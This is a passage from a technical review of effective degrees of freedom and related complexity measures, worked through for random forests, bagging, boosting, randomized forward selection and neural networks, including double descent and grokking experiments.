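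The researchers concluded that the randomness regularizes the forest, much as a penalty does in ridge regression or the lasso. If so, it should help most when the data are noisy. They tested this by varying the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise, from 0.05 to 6. The advantage of the usual forest over bagging shrank as the ratio rose, and at high ratios bagging predicted better. The best share of candidate inputs also rose with the ratio. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) similarly suggests that a randomized method of selecting variables should consider a smaller share of the features when the signal is weak.

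In 2017, Abraham Wyner and colleagues proposed that forests succeed because they interpolate. They argued that forests fit every noisy response exactly, but averaging confines the effect of the noise to a small area around each training point, so the fitted surface is smooth with narrow spikes. Mentch and Zhou object that this explanation applies equally to bagging and leaves the random choice of inputs without a role. They also point out that bootstrapped regression forests do not interpolate, because each bootstrap sample omits about 37 per cent of the observations. In their example, the sixth of 11 responses is 1 and the rest are 0. A fully grown tree predicts 1 at the sixth point only if its bootstrap sample includes that point. The probability of inclusion is 0.65, so a large bagged ensemble predicts about 0.65 there.

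### Why more trees leave the covariance-based number unchanged

Curth and colleagues repeated the nonlinear simulation with 500 observations and five inputs, and also varied the number of trees. For bootstrapped trees of limited depth, they confirmed that the degrees of freedom depend on the share of candidate inputs. At any given share, a single tree and a large forest had the same degrees of freedom, although the forest predicted better at both training and new inputs. For full-depth trees, even the share of candidate inputs made almost no difference to the degrees of freedom.

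They offer a conjecture about how each prediction depends on its own response, but the effect of forest size has a short proof. The covariance of yᵢ with an average of predictions is the average of the separate covariances. The same random procedure generates every tree in a forest, so these covariances have the same expected value. A forest of any size therefore has the same degrees of freedom as one of its randomized trees.

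If a bootstrap sample includes observation i, a full-depth tree reproduces yᵢ, so the covariance between yᵢ and its fitted value is σ². If the sample omits it, the tree does not depend on yᵢ, and the covariance is zero. When all inputs are distinct, the degrees of freedom are therefore n times the probability of inclusion, or about 0.63n, regardless of which inputs the splits consider. With 500 observations, this is 316. Without bootstrapping, every full-depth tree and forest reproduces every yᵢ, so the degrees of freedom are 500.

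Curth and colleagues say that the covariance-based number falls short of explaining the forest's better performance. For fixed-X error, though, the number still gives the correct optimism, by Efron's identity. The squared error of an average prediction equals the average squared error of the trees minus the variance of their predictions. If two trees predict 4 and 6 and the response is 5, each has a squared error of 1, while their average has an error of 0. For a fresh response of 7, the trees' errors average 5 and the error of the average prediction is 4. Averaging lowers the error by 1 in both cases. It therefore reduces training error and fixed-X error by the same amount and leaves the optimism unchanged. An analyst who adds the usual penalty to the training error would still find the forest better.

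Trees that interpolate fit the training data exactly, so they differ only at new inputs. Averaging them therefore helps only there, and no measure based only on the fitted values can capture that benefit.

### Elder's bagged trees

Elder's perturbation experiment seems to contradict the proof that forest size has no effect. Elder found that each additional split added 3.67 degrees of freedom to a single tree, but only 3.05 to an ensemble of five bagged trees. With eight irrelevant inputs included, the figures were 4.96 and 4.15. Elder concluded that a bagged ensemble can be simpler than its component trees, which would explain why ensembles predict well despite their apparent complexity.

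The two results differ because Elder apparently grew the single tree on the full data and the bagged trees on bootstrap samples. The slopes in Ye's method average across trees just as covariances do, so the bag should have the same expected effective number of parameters as one tree grown on a bootstrap sample, and going from five trees to 500 would not lower it. The reduction of about a sixth must therefore come from the bootstrap samples, unless it is due to chance. Elder used only 50 refits, but both comparisons showed a reduction.

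The bootstrap can have this effect only through the choice of splits. With or without bootstrapping, the weights of the responses in their own fitted values add up to 1 in each leaf, so their total over the tree is the number of leaves. If bootstrapped trees have fewer degrees of freedom than ordinary trees with the same number of leaves, the search for splits must add fewer. Elder's experiment is evidence that resampling can make a tree's splits less sensitive to the responses, but not that averaging reduces the covariance-based number.

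### Weights at new inputs

Curth and colleagues measured the effect of averaging using the squared length of the weights at new inputs. They grew forests of full-depth trees without bootstrapping. The effective number of parameters on the training inputs stayed at 500 for every forest, while the number on new inputs fell as they added trees, and fell further when they allowed fewer candidate features at each split. Adding trees never made predictions worse. Reducing the number of candidate features helped up to a point and then hurt, as raising k does in nearest neighbours. On four real data sets, the smoothing effect was the same, but using a very small share of the features at each split did little or no harm.

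They use the difference between the train-time and test-time effective numbers of parameters to measure the spiky but smooth surface Wyner and colleagues described. The difference grew with the randomness in the splits and shrank quickly as the trees became shallower, but it also appeared in forests that do not interpolate, including bootstrapped ones. They therefore regard the interpolation explanation as a special case of Mentch and Zhou's. On this account, the randomness makes the trees disagree between training points, and the disagreement produces the smoothing.

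The smoothing also increases with distance from the training data. In another experiment, the researchers created test inputs by adding random offsets to the training inputs. Larger offsets gave the same trained forest more effective neighbours, while a single full-depth tree always had one.

Forests also predicted better than single trees at new inputs when the responses contained no noise, so resistance to noise cannot be the whole explanation. But at the training inputs, bagging noiseless data only made predictions worse. Curth and colleagues attribute part of the gain at new inputs to the wider range of functions a forest can represent. They trained 50 versions of each model on the same noiseless data, changing only the random seed, and compared the best version of each. The best forest had a much lower error than the best single tree grown with the same randomness in its splits.

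Whether this counts as a reduction in bias depends on the definition. In the usual statistical definition, bias is the error of the average prediction over all data sets and random choices. A forest has the same average prediction as one of its trees, so it has the same bias and improves only by reducing variance. Curth and colleagues measure bias from the best model that the procedure could produce on the given data, and by that definition a forest can have less bias than a tree. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) also gives a worked example in which averaging reduces both squared bias and variance.

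A random forest can have higher or lower bias than bagging. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) reports that randomizing the splits increased squared bias at every signal-to-noise ratio, with one exception. It also describes earlier work on "hidden patterns", narrow jumps in the true function that bagging misses and randomized splits can find. In such cases, the randomness can reduce bias.

### When randomization raises the degrees of freedom

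Mentch and Zhou found in simulations that randomness lowers the degrees of freedom. In *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) proved when this happens in a simpler procedure, randomized forward selection. Forward selection adds one feature at a time to a linear regression, always choosing the one that most reduces the training error. In the randomized version, each step considers only m randomly chosen features out of the p available, and the final prediction averages many such runs. A tree also chooses its splits greedily, but the available splits change as it grows.

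Suppose the features are orthonormal, and rank them by the absolute size of their least-squares coefficients. Let wⱼ be the probability that a randomized run of k steps selects the feature with rank j, and let dⱼ be the degrees of freedom that ordinary forward selection adds at its jth step. Chen and colleagues prove that the averaged procedure has

df = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₚdₚ

Ordinary forward selection gives weight 1 to the first k ranks and 0 to the rest. Randomization moves some of that weight to lower ranks. This shift lowers the total degrees of freedom if each step of ordinary forward selection adds fewer degrees of freedom than the step before. Chen and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the signal is weak enough.

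When a few real effects stand out clearly, the opposite can happen. Take 100 features, noise variance 1 and a single step:

| Candidates considered | df, no signal | df, one strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| 33 at random | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 at random | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without a signal, the degrees of freedom equal the expected largest squared coefficient among the candidates, so fewer candidates mean fewer degrees of freedom. If one feature has a true coefficient of 8, a full search finds it almost every time, so searching adds no degrees of freedom beyond the 1.0 for fitting the coefficient. A search of 33 random features misses it two-thirds of the time and then picks the best of 33 noise features, which uses 5.8 degrees of freedom. The average is 0.33 × 1.0 + 0.67 × 5.8 = 4.2. With only one candidate there is no search, so the degrees of freedom return to 1.

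The increase can be much larger when several effects are equally strong. A full search keeps all of them, but a restricted search may miss some, and the noise influences which ones it keeps. The model that keeps one of two equally good variables is unstable in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also simulated 1,000 observations of 100 correlated features, 10 of which had real effects. They chose the number of candidates by cross-validation. At signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.25, randomization lowered both the degrees of freedom and the prediction error at every number of steps. At a ratio of 1, it raised the degrees of freedom near 10 steps. Randomization also raised the prediction error at exactly 10 steps, but lowered it at every other number.

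These results weaken the comparison with ridge regression. A larger ridge penalty always raises the training error and lowers the degrees of freedom, but randomized selection can lower both, and it can also raise the degrees of freedom. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees hold for random forests.

### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another. Each new tree fits the residuals of the current model, and the algorithm adds its predictions after multiplying them by a learning rate η, usually well below 1. The first tree's weights are η times ordinary tree weights. Later trees also depend on the original responses, but only through the residuals, so their weights need a correction. If aₚ(x) is the weight vector of the pth tree as though it had been fitted to the responses themselves, the model after p rounds has

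sₚ(x) = sₚ₋₁(x) + η[aₚ(x) − average of sₚ₋₁(xᵢ) over the training points in the leaf of x]

The average in the brackets removes what the earlier trees already predict in that leaf.

In an example with three training points and a learning rate of 0.5, the first tree groups points 1 and 2, and the second groups points 2 and 3. After one round, the weights at point 2 are (1/4, 1/4, 0). The second tree's own weights at point 2 are (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the average of the first-round weights at points 2 and 3 is (1/8, 1/8, 1/4). Subtracting this average from the tree's own weights and adding half the result to the first-round weights at point 2 gives (3/16, 7/16, 2/16). The squared length of the weight vector at point 2 therefore rises from 0.125 to 0.242.

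Averaging more trees in a forest shortens the weight vectors, but adding boosting rounds generally lengthens them, because each round fits the responses more closely. In the simulation by Curth and colleagues, the effective number of parameters rose with the number of rounds at both train time and test time, and it rose faster at train time. The weights of a boosted model need not add up to 1 (here they add up to 0.75), so the effective number of neighbours does not apply directly.

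### Double descent in trees and boosting

In 2023, Curth and colleagues also repeated the 2019 double descent experiments with trees and boosting, using the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits as for regression. In the tree experiment, they first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once every leaf contained only one class, the tree could not grow further, so they added parameters by averaging more full-depth trees. The test error peaked near this switch and then fell.

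Varying the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately removed the double descent. For a fixed number of trees, the error either fell and then rose or levelled off as the trees grew. Adding trees while keeping the number of leaves fixed only lowered the error. Switching earlier from growing larger trees to adding more of them moved or eliminated the peak, even in models that never interpolated.

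The boosting experiment used trees with 10 leaves and a high learning rate of 0.85. It added rounds until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several independently trained boosted models. Here too, the second descent began at the switch from adding rounds to averaging models. As expected from the weights, more leaves or more rounds raised the effective number of parameters at test time, while averaging lowered it. As in the regression experiment, plotting the test error against this number gave U-shaped curves.

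Curth and colleagues also tried using the effective number of parameters to choose between boosted models that all interpolate the training data. Training error cannot distinguish these models because it is zero for all of them. When they varied tree size and learning rate, models with a lower test-time effective number of parameters tended to have lower test error. They describe this evidence as anecdotal.

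Other measures do not fall when trees are averaged. According to Curth and colleagues, a 2021 study found that forests do not have lower Rademacher complexity than individual trees. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, propose a measure that rises with the number of trees. It is 1 minus the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs. In a single tree, two inputs have similarity 1 if they share a leaf and 0 otherwise. In a forest, a natural extension is to use the share of trees in which the two inputs share a leaf. If they share a leaf in one of two trees, the squared similarity is 1/4 for the forest but averages 1/2 over the separate trees, so the forest is more complex by this measure. The measures disagree because Allerbo and Schön's describes the flexibility of the model class, while the test-time number describes how widely a trained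 model spreads its weight over the responses.

### What the weights leave out

A tree's weights depend on the responses, because the responses determine the splits. The length of the weights measures only how the leaves average the responses and leaves out the sensitivity that comes from changes in the splits. In a single tree without bootstrapping, each of the r training points in a leaf has a weight vector of squared length 1/r, so each leaf adds 1 to the train-time number, and the total is the number of leaves. In the earlier simulation by Wang and colleagues, a 16-leaf tree that searched 10 inputs had 48.5 effective degrees of freedom. Its train-time number is 16, which leaves out the 32.5 degrees of freedom that came from searching for splits. The number would also be 16 if the tree had searched only one input, so it cannot reflect the effect that Mentch and Zhou found.

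Curth and colleagues tested how much error comes from treating a forest's weights as fixed when calculating its variance. They kept the inputs fixed, drew new responses 20 times, refitted the forests and compared the actual variance with the fixed-weight formula, σ² times the squared length of the weight vector. The formula substantially underestimated the variance, except at the training inputs of interpolating forests. It was accurate when they fixed the tree structures in advance.

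Random variation in the tree structures also contributes to the extra variance. When the researchers built the trees from shuffled responses, so that the structures were random and unrelated to the real responses, the formula underestimated the variance even more. In an ordinary forest, the responses make some structures more likely than others, which partly offsets the variation due to chance.

The weight-based number still ranked forests of the same tree depth correctly by their actual variance, so it is a reasonable guide to the effect of adding trees. It is less reliable for comparing depths, because deeper trees had longer weight vectors but a lower actual variance at the training inputs. Comparing different methods raises a similar problem. A tree with 16 leaves and a least-squares regression with 16 features have the same train-time number, but that number includes everything the procedure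 learned from the responses only for the regression.

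## Neural networks: approximate counts and rival measures

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the network's parameters. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to lower the error on a batch of training points.

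A neural network's fitted values are not linear in the responses, because every training step depends on weights that earlier steps fitted to those responses. No exact trace formula applies, so the direct way to measure their sensitivity to the responses is to retrain the network on altered responses, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Training is also random, so two runs on identical data with different starting weights and batches give different predictions.

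The random choices made in training are independent of the responses, so the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ equals the average of the covariances with those choices held fixed. An analyst can therefore use the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, to train on the original and the altered responses.

### An early estimate with shared seeds

Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the degrees of freedom of classification networks. With k classes, each label becomes k − 1 indicators, each equal to 1 if the observation belongs to its class and 0 otherwise. The degrees of freedom are the sum of the rates at which each predicted probability changes with its own indicator. To estimate this sum, Gao and Jojic added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the indicators, trained a second network with the same seed, and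 applied the random-probe calculation. The seed must be the same because the calculation divides the change in predictions by the noise's standard deviation. If a new seed moved a prediction by 0.1, dividing by 0.00001 would give 10,000.

Gao and Jojic's smallest example was a network with nine parameters that learns whether exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". It had four degrees of freedom. Only four different inputs exist, and any model that can fit the average response at each of them has four degrees of freedom, however many weights it has. This is a simpler explanation than the one Gao and Jojic give, which is based on ties between the weights.

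They then trained networks with one to four hidden layers. On 5,000 simulated observations, the networks had roughly one degree of freedom per 100 parameters. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, sharply lowered the degrees of freedom. On two collections of 50,000 images, the degrees of freedom were again far below the parameter count.

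Some of this gap would exist even if the network reproduced every label. The largest network had four hidden layers of 700 units, or about 3.6 million parameters for colour images. A network that reproduces every label of 50,000 images in 10 classes has 450,000 degrees of freedom, about an eighth of that parameter count. For the simulated data, which had four classes, reproducing every label would take 15,000 degrees of freedom. The estimates for those networks were in the hundreds at most, so the networks were far from reproducing every label.

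Gao and Jojic also used the effective number of parameters as a penalty on the training error. On all three data sets, the resulting ranking of networks had a correlation of about 0.99 with the ranking by five-fold cross-validation. With the parameter count as the penalty, the correlation was between −0.67 and −0.95. Each estimate of the effective number used only one perturbed copy of the labels. Sharing that copy across networks makes comparisons between them more reliable but does not remove the error in the overall level of the estimates.

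### Small networks and flipped labels

In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Jia Zhou and Douglas Landsittel studied much smaller networks with yes-or-no responses. Like Hauenstein and colleagues before them, they compared an estimate from flipped labels with the drop in log-likelihood under cross-validation. The networks had one hidden layer of 2, 5 or 10 units and weight decay of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The simulated data sets had 200, 500 or 1,000 observations.

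With 10 hidden units, the weakest decay and 200 responses of pure noise, the averages were:

| Inputs | Parameters | Distinct inputs in the data | Perturbation | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes-or-no | 41 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 yes-or-no | 61 | 16 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| 8 yes-or-no | 101 | about 139 | 124 | 272 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 200 | 178 | 404 |

The perturbation estimate follows the number of distinct inputs much more closely than the number of parameters. It is between 89 and 95 per cent of the number of distinct inputs in every row, which suggests that the network nearly reproduces the average response at each one. The estimate exceeds the parameter count in the last two rows, which can happen because a network's possible fits do not form a convex set.

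The difference between old and new inputs explains the gap between the two estimates better than misspecification, the cause Zhou and Landsittel propose. With two yes-or-no inputs, each omitted observation has the same inputs as dozens of training observations, so cross-validation measures something close to fixed-X error. With continuous inputs, every omitted observation has new inputs. The log-likelihood also penalises confident wrong predictions without limit, so the estimate can reach 404 with only 200 observations. Zhou and Landsittel argue that cross-validation depends on the likelihood, which they regard as unreliable when the model does not describe the data. But the model does include the process that generated this noise, because a network whose output weights are all zero predicts a constant probability.

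Stronger weight decay brings the two estimates closer. With eight continuous inputs and a decay of 0.1, they fall to 116 and 149. Perturbation is also far more stable. In the last row of the table, its reported standard error is 0.95, compared with 57 for cross-validation.

Zhou and Landsittel expected a real signal to narrow the gap by raising the perturbation estimate and lowering the cross-validated one. To test this, they generated responses from a network of the same form as the fitted one. With 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and the weakest decay, the signal lowered the cross-validated estimate by 224 at 200 observations but raised it by 58 at 1,000. The perturbation estimate rose at both sizes, by 2 and 102 respectively. Their results often, but not always, followed the expected pattern.

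They found a similar contrast in records of 189 births, with low birth weight as the response. For a 10-unit network with the two predictors that cross-validation selected, perturbation gave an estimate of 9.3 effective parameters and cross-validation gave 8.8. With all eight predictors, the estimates were 125 and 270, and the network predicted much worse than a model with no predictors.

Such comparisons are practical only for small networks. One simulated setting, with a single flipped label per refit, took two million fits.

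### Writing a trained network as a smoother

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, avoid refitting by reconstructing the weights that a trained network gives to the training responses. For a network with one output, trained on squared error, the derivation has four steps:

1. Write the final prediction at x as the initial prediction plus the change from every training step. This is exact.
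2. Approximate each change by the gradient of the prediction, which measures how fast it moves with each network weight, multiplied by the change in the weights. This is accurate when the steps are small.
3. In plain gradient descent, the change in the weights is a weighted sum of the gradients at the batch's training points, with their current residuals as weights. The change in the prediction at x is therefore a weighted sum of residuals. The weight on residual i, written aᵢ(x), is the learning rate times the inner product of the gradients at x and xᵢ, divided by the batch size. It is zero for points outside the batch.
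4. Replace each residual by the response minus the current prediction, which the earlier steps have already expressed as a weighted sum of responses plus a constant.

If a(x) is the vector of weights from the third step, the weights on the responses after training step t are

sₜ(x) = sₜ₋₁(x) + a(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) sₜ₋₁(xᵢ)

starting from zero. The last term removes what the network already predicts. The recursion has the same structure as the one for gradient boosting, with products of gradients in place of shared leaves.

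Suppose there are two training points, both in every batch, and the gradients stay fixed. At each training input, a(x) gives 0.5 to the point's own residual and 0.1 to the other's. At a new input, it gives 0.3 to each. The weights then develop as follows:

| Training steps | Weights at first training input | Train-time number | Weights at new input | Test-time number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.36 |
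| 2 | 0.74, 0.10 | 1.12 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Many | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The network ends up reproducing both training responses, yet it averages them at the new input.

A network's gradients change during training. An older approximation ignores this and expands the network once, around its starting weights. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with one that expands the network again at every training step, using a three-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Expanding at every step reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude, and the approximate model's accuracy was visually indistinguishable from the network's. But the learning rate must be small, and for one later experiment they had to cut it to a tenth of its original value.

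Because the gradients depend on the responses the network has already fitted, the network is an adaptive smoother. The train-time and test-time numbers are calculated with the smoother's weights held fixed, so they leave out the sensitivity that comes from changes in the gradients, just as they leave out the effect of searching for splits in a tree.

### Double descent and grokking

Jeffares and colleagues first repeated a double descent experiment from 2019. They trained networks with one hidden layer of between 1 and 5,000 units to distinguish cats from dogs in 1,000 small greyscale images. The test error fell, rose and fell again as the networks grew. The train-time effective number of parameters rose throughout, while the test-time number fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. The same divergence appeared on handwritten digits when the researchers changed 20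 per cent of the training labels at random. Without that label noise, larger networks predicted better and there was no double descent.

They then studied grokking, in which test error improves long after a network fits its training data. One experiment trained a network of 500 units to learn a quadratic function from 550 observations. The other used handwritten digits and starting weights six times their usual size. In both, the late improvement coincided with a growing gap between the train-time and test-time numbers. When a change to one setting delayed the improvement, the gap also opened later. In one version of the quadratic task, test error rose at first, and the test-time number was above the train-time number before dropping below it.

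With starting weights of the usual size, the digit network found a good solution in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters. Jeffares and colleagues explain that large starting weights produce large initial predictions, which the network first has to unlearn.

This evidence shows that the two numbers diverge when test error improves, but it does not establish the cause. Neither number includes the constant left over from the initial predictions. This constant shrinks to zero at the training inputs as the network fits the data, but it may not do so at new inputs. In the experiment with large starting weights, the constant could account for part of the test error without affecting either number.

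### Counting the directions that the data determine

Other counts with similar names measure how firmly the data fix the network's weights. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trace their version to the early 1990s. David MacKay used it to count the directions in weight space that the data had determined in a Bayesian neural network. John Moody proposed it as a guide to generalization error and to the choice of network architecture. The formula is

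effective dimensionality = Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + z)

where z is a positive constant and the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction. In Bayesian linear regression with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1/z for each coefficient, each term is the share of the prior variance that the data remove in that direction. A steep direction counts as nearly one parameter and a flat one as nearly zero.

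For linear regression with squared error, the eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the feature matrix. If z is the ridge penalty, the sum equals tr(S), the classical effective number of parameters. The three-feature ridge example again gives 2.2.

The agreement extends approximately to a network if training with weight decay reaches a minimum of the penalised loss and the residuals are small. A slight change in the responses then shifts that minimum, but less in directions where the loss curves sharply. Adding up the changes in the fitted values gives the same sum, with z as the weight decay. The agreement can fail if training stops early, or if a small change in the responses leads the network to a different minimum.

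The Hessian also depends on how the network represents its function. Suppose a single unit with prediction w₂ × max(0, w₁x) is trained on one observation with x = 1 and y = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictions for every x. The Hessian's nonzero eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², so with z = 1 the effective dimensionality is 0.67 for the first pair of weights and 0.99 for the second. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

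In experiments that show what the count captures, they trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters. Moving its weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions did not change the class it assigned to any point, but moving them by 0.1 along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

For larger networks, Maddox and colleagues used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and varied its width. Among models with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality correlated at 0.94 with test loss and 0.92 with test error. The logarithm of the path norm, a measure of the size of the weights, did about as well, at 0.94 and 0.98. They prefer effective dimensionality because it is easier to interpret and less sensitive to experimental details. They computed only 100 eigenvalues for these networks, so the count could not exceed 100. The result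 is adequate as an absolute count only if the remaining eigenvalues contribute little.

Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses this count to explain double descent. Once many solutions fit the training data perfectly, adding parameters increases the share of flat solutions, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson concedes that other factors also affect generalization and that flatter solutions sometimes predict worse.

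The explanation has a problem in minimum-norm regression. With squared error, the Hessian depends only on the features, so how the signal spreads over the coefficients cannot affect it. Adding a feature never lowers a nonzero eigenvalue, so for fixed z and a fixed scale of the features, the effective dimensionality cannot fall as features are added. Yet Maddox and colleagues report a fall in a linear regression with 200 observations. Under their formula, a fall requires something else to change along with the number of features, such as z or the features' scale.

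### Similarity between inputs

Allerbo and Schön also apply their similarity-based complexity measure for trees and forests to models with features. The similarity of two inputs is then the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. If most pairs of vectors are nearly parallel, the model cannot easily give different inputs unrelated predictions, and the complexity measure is low.

For a network, the features are the gradients of the prediction with respect to the weights, which Jeffares and colleagues also use. Because these gradients change during training, Allerbo and Schön average the measure over the training steps, weighting each step by how much it reduces the loss. If 90 per cent of the reduction in loss occurs when the measure is 0.4 and the rest when it is 0.8, the average is 0.44.

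For models with fixed features, the measure does not depend on the responses or on any penalty. A heavily penalised model can therefore score high on the measure but have few effective degrees of freedom. Allerbo and Schön intend this result, because they want to measure what a model could fit.

The measures behave very differently in minimum-norm regression. With 100 observations, independent standard normal features and z = 1, they are approximately:

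| Features | Classical number | Test-time number | Effective dimensionality | Feature similarity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 84 | 0.989 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 100 | 0.999 |

Only the test-time effective number of parameters falls beyond the peak in test error. The feature similarity measure equals 1 − 1/p here, so it keeps rising as p passes n, and a plot of test error against it still shows double descent.

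Allerbo and Schön repeated the experiment with cats and dogs and found that the similarity measure eventually fell as the networks grew. Double descent disappeared when they plotted the error against the measure, in line with the fall in the test-time number that Jeffares and colleagues found. On handwritten digits, the fall coincided with a change in the starting weights. Following the 2019 experiment, they started each small network from the trained weights of the previous one, but the large networks from random weights. Allerbo and Schön conclude that the double descent in that experiment may be an artefact of this change.

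They also object that the test-time number and the random-X degrees of freedom define complexity through generalization error, so that double descent disappears by construction. For the test-time number, their proof covers only pure-noise responses, where bias plays no part. The objection is stronger for emergent random-X degrees of freedom, which analysts calculate from the test error.

### The largest networks

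The largest network in these studies had about 3.6 million parameters, and Gao and Jojic estimated its response sensitivity. The telescoping experiments on double descent used networks with up to 5,000 hidden units, or about 330,000 parameters, and 1,000 training images. The telescoping method needs the gradient at every training and test input at every step, and one run through all the network sizes took an average of 36 hours. Jeffares and colleagues think the method would likely require too much computation for extremely large networks without further approximations.

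Effective dimensionality can probably be calculated for somewhat larger networks than Allerbo and Schön's measure can. Maddox and colleagues calculated it for ResNet18s of varying width, using only the leading eigenvalues. A ResNet18 of standard width has about 11 million parameters. Allerbo and Schön used networks with a single hidden layer and calculated their measure on 20 training images at a time.

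For language models with billions of parameters, Wilson cites upper bounds on test error that depend on how far one can compress the trained model. Compressibility is a property of the model's weights and does not measure how strongly its predictions follow the training responses. Gao and Jojic's method would need only one additional training run, but even one is very expensive for a large language model.
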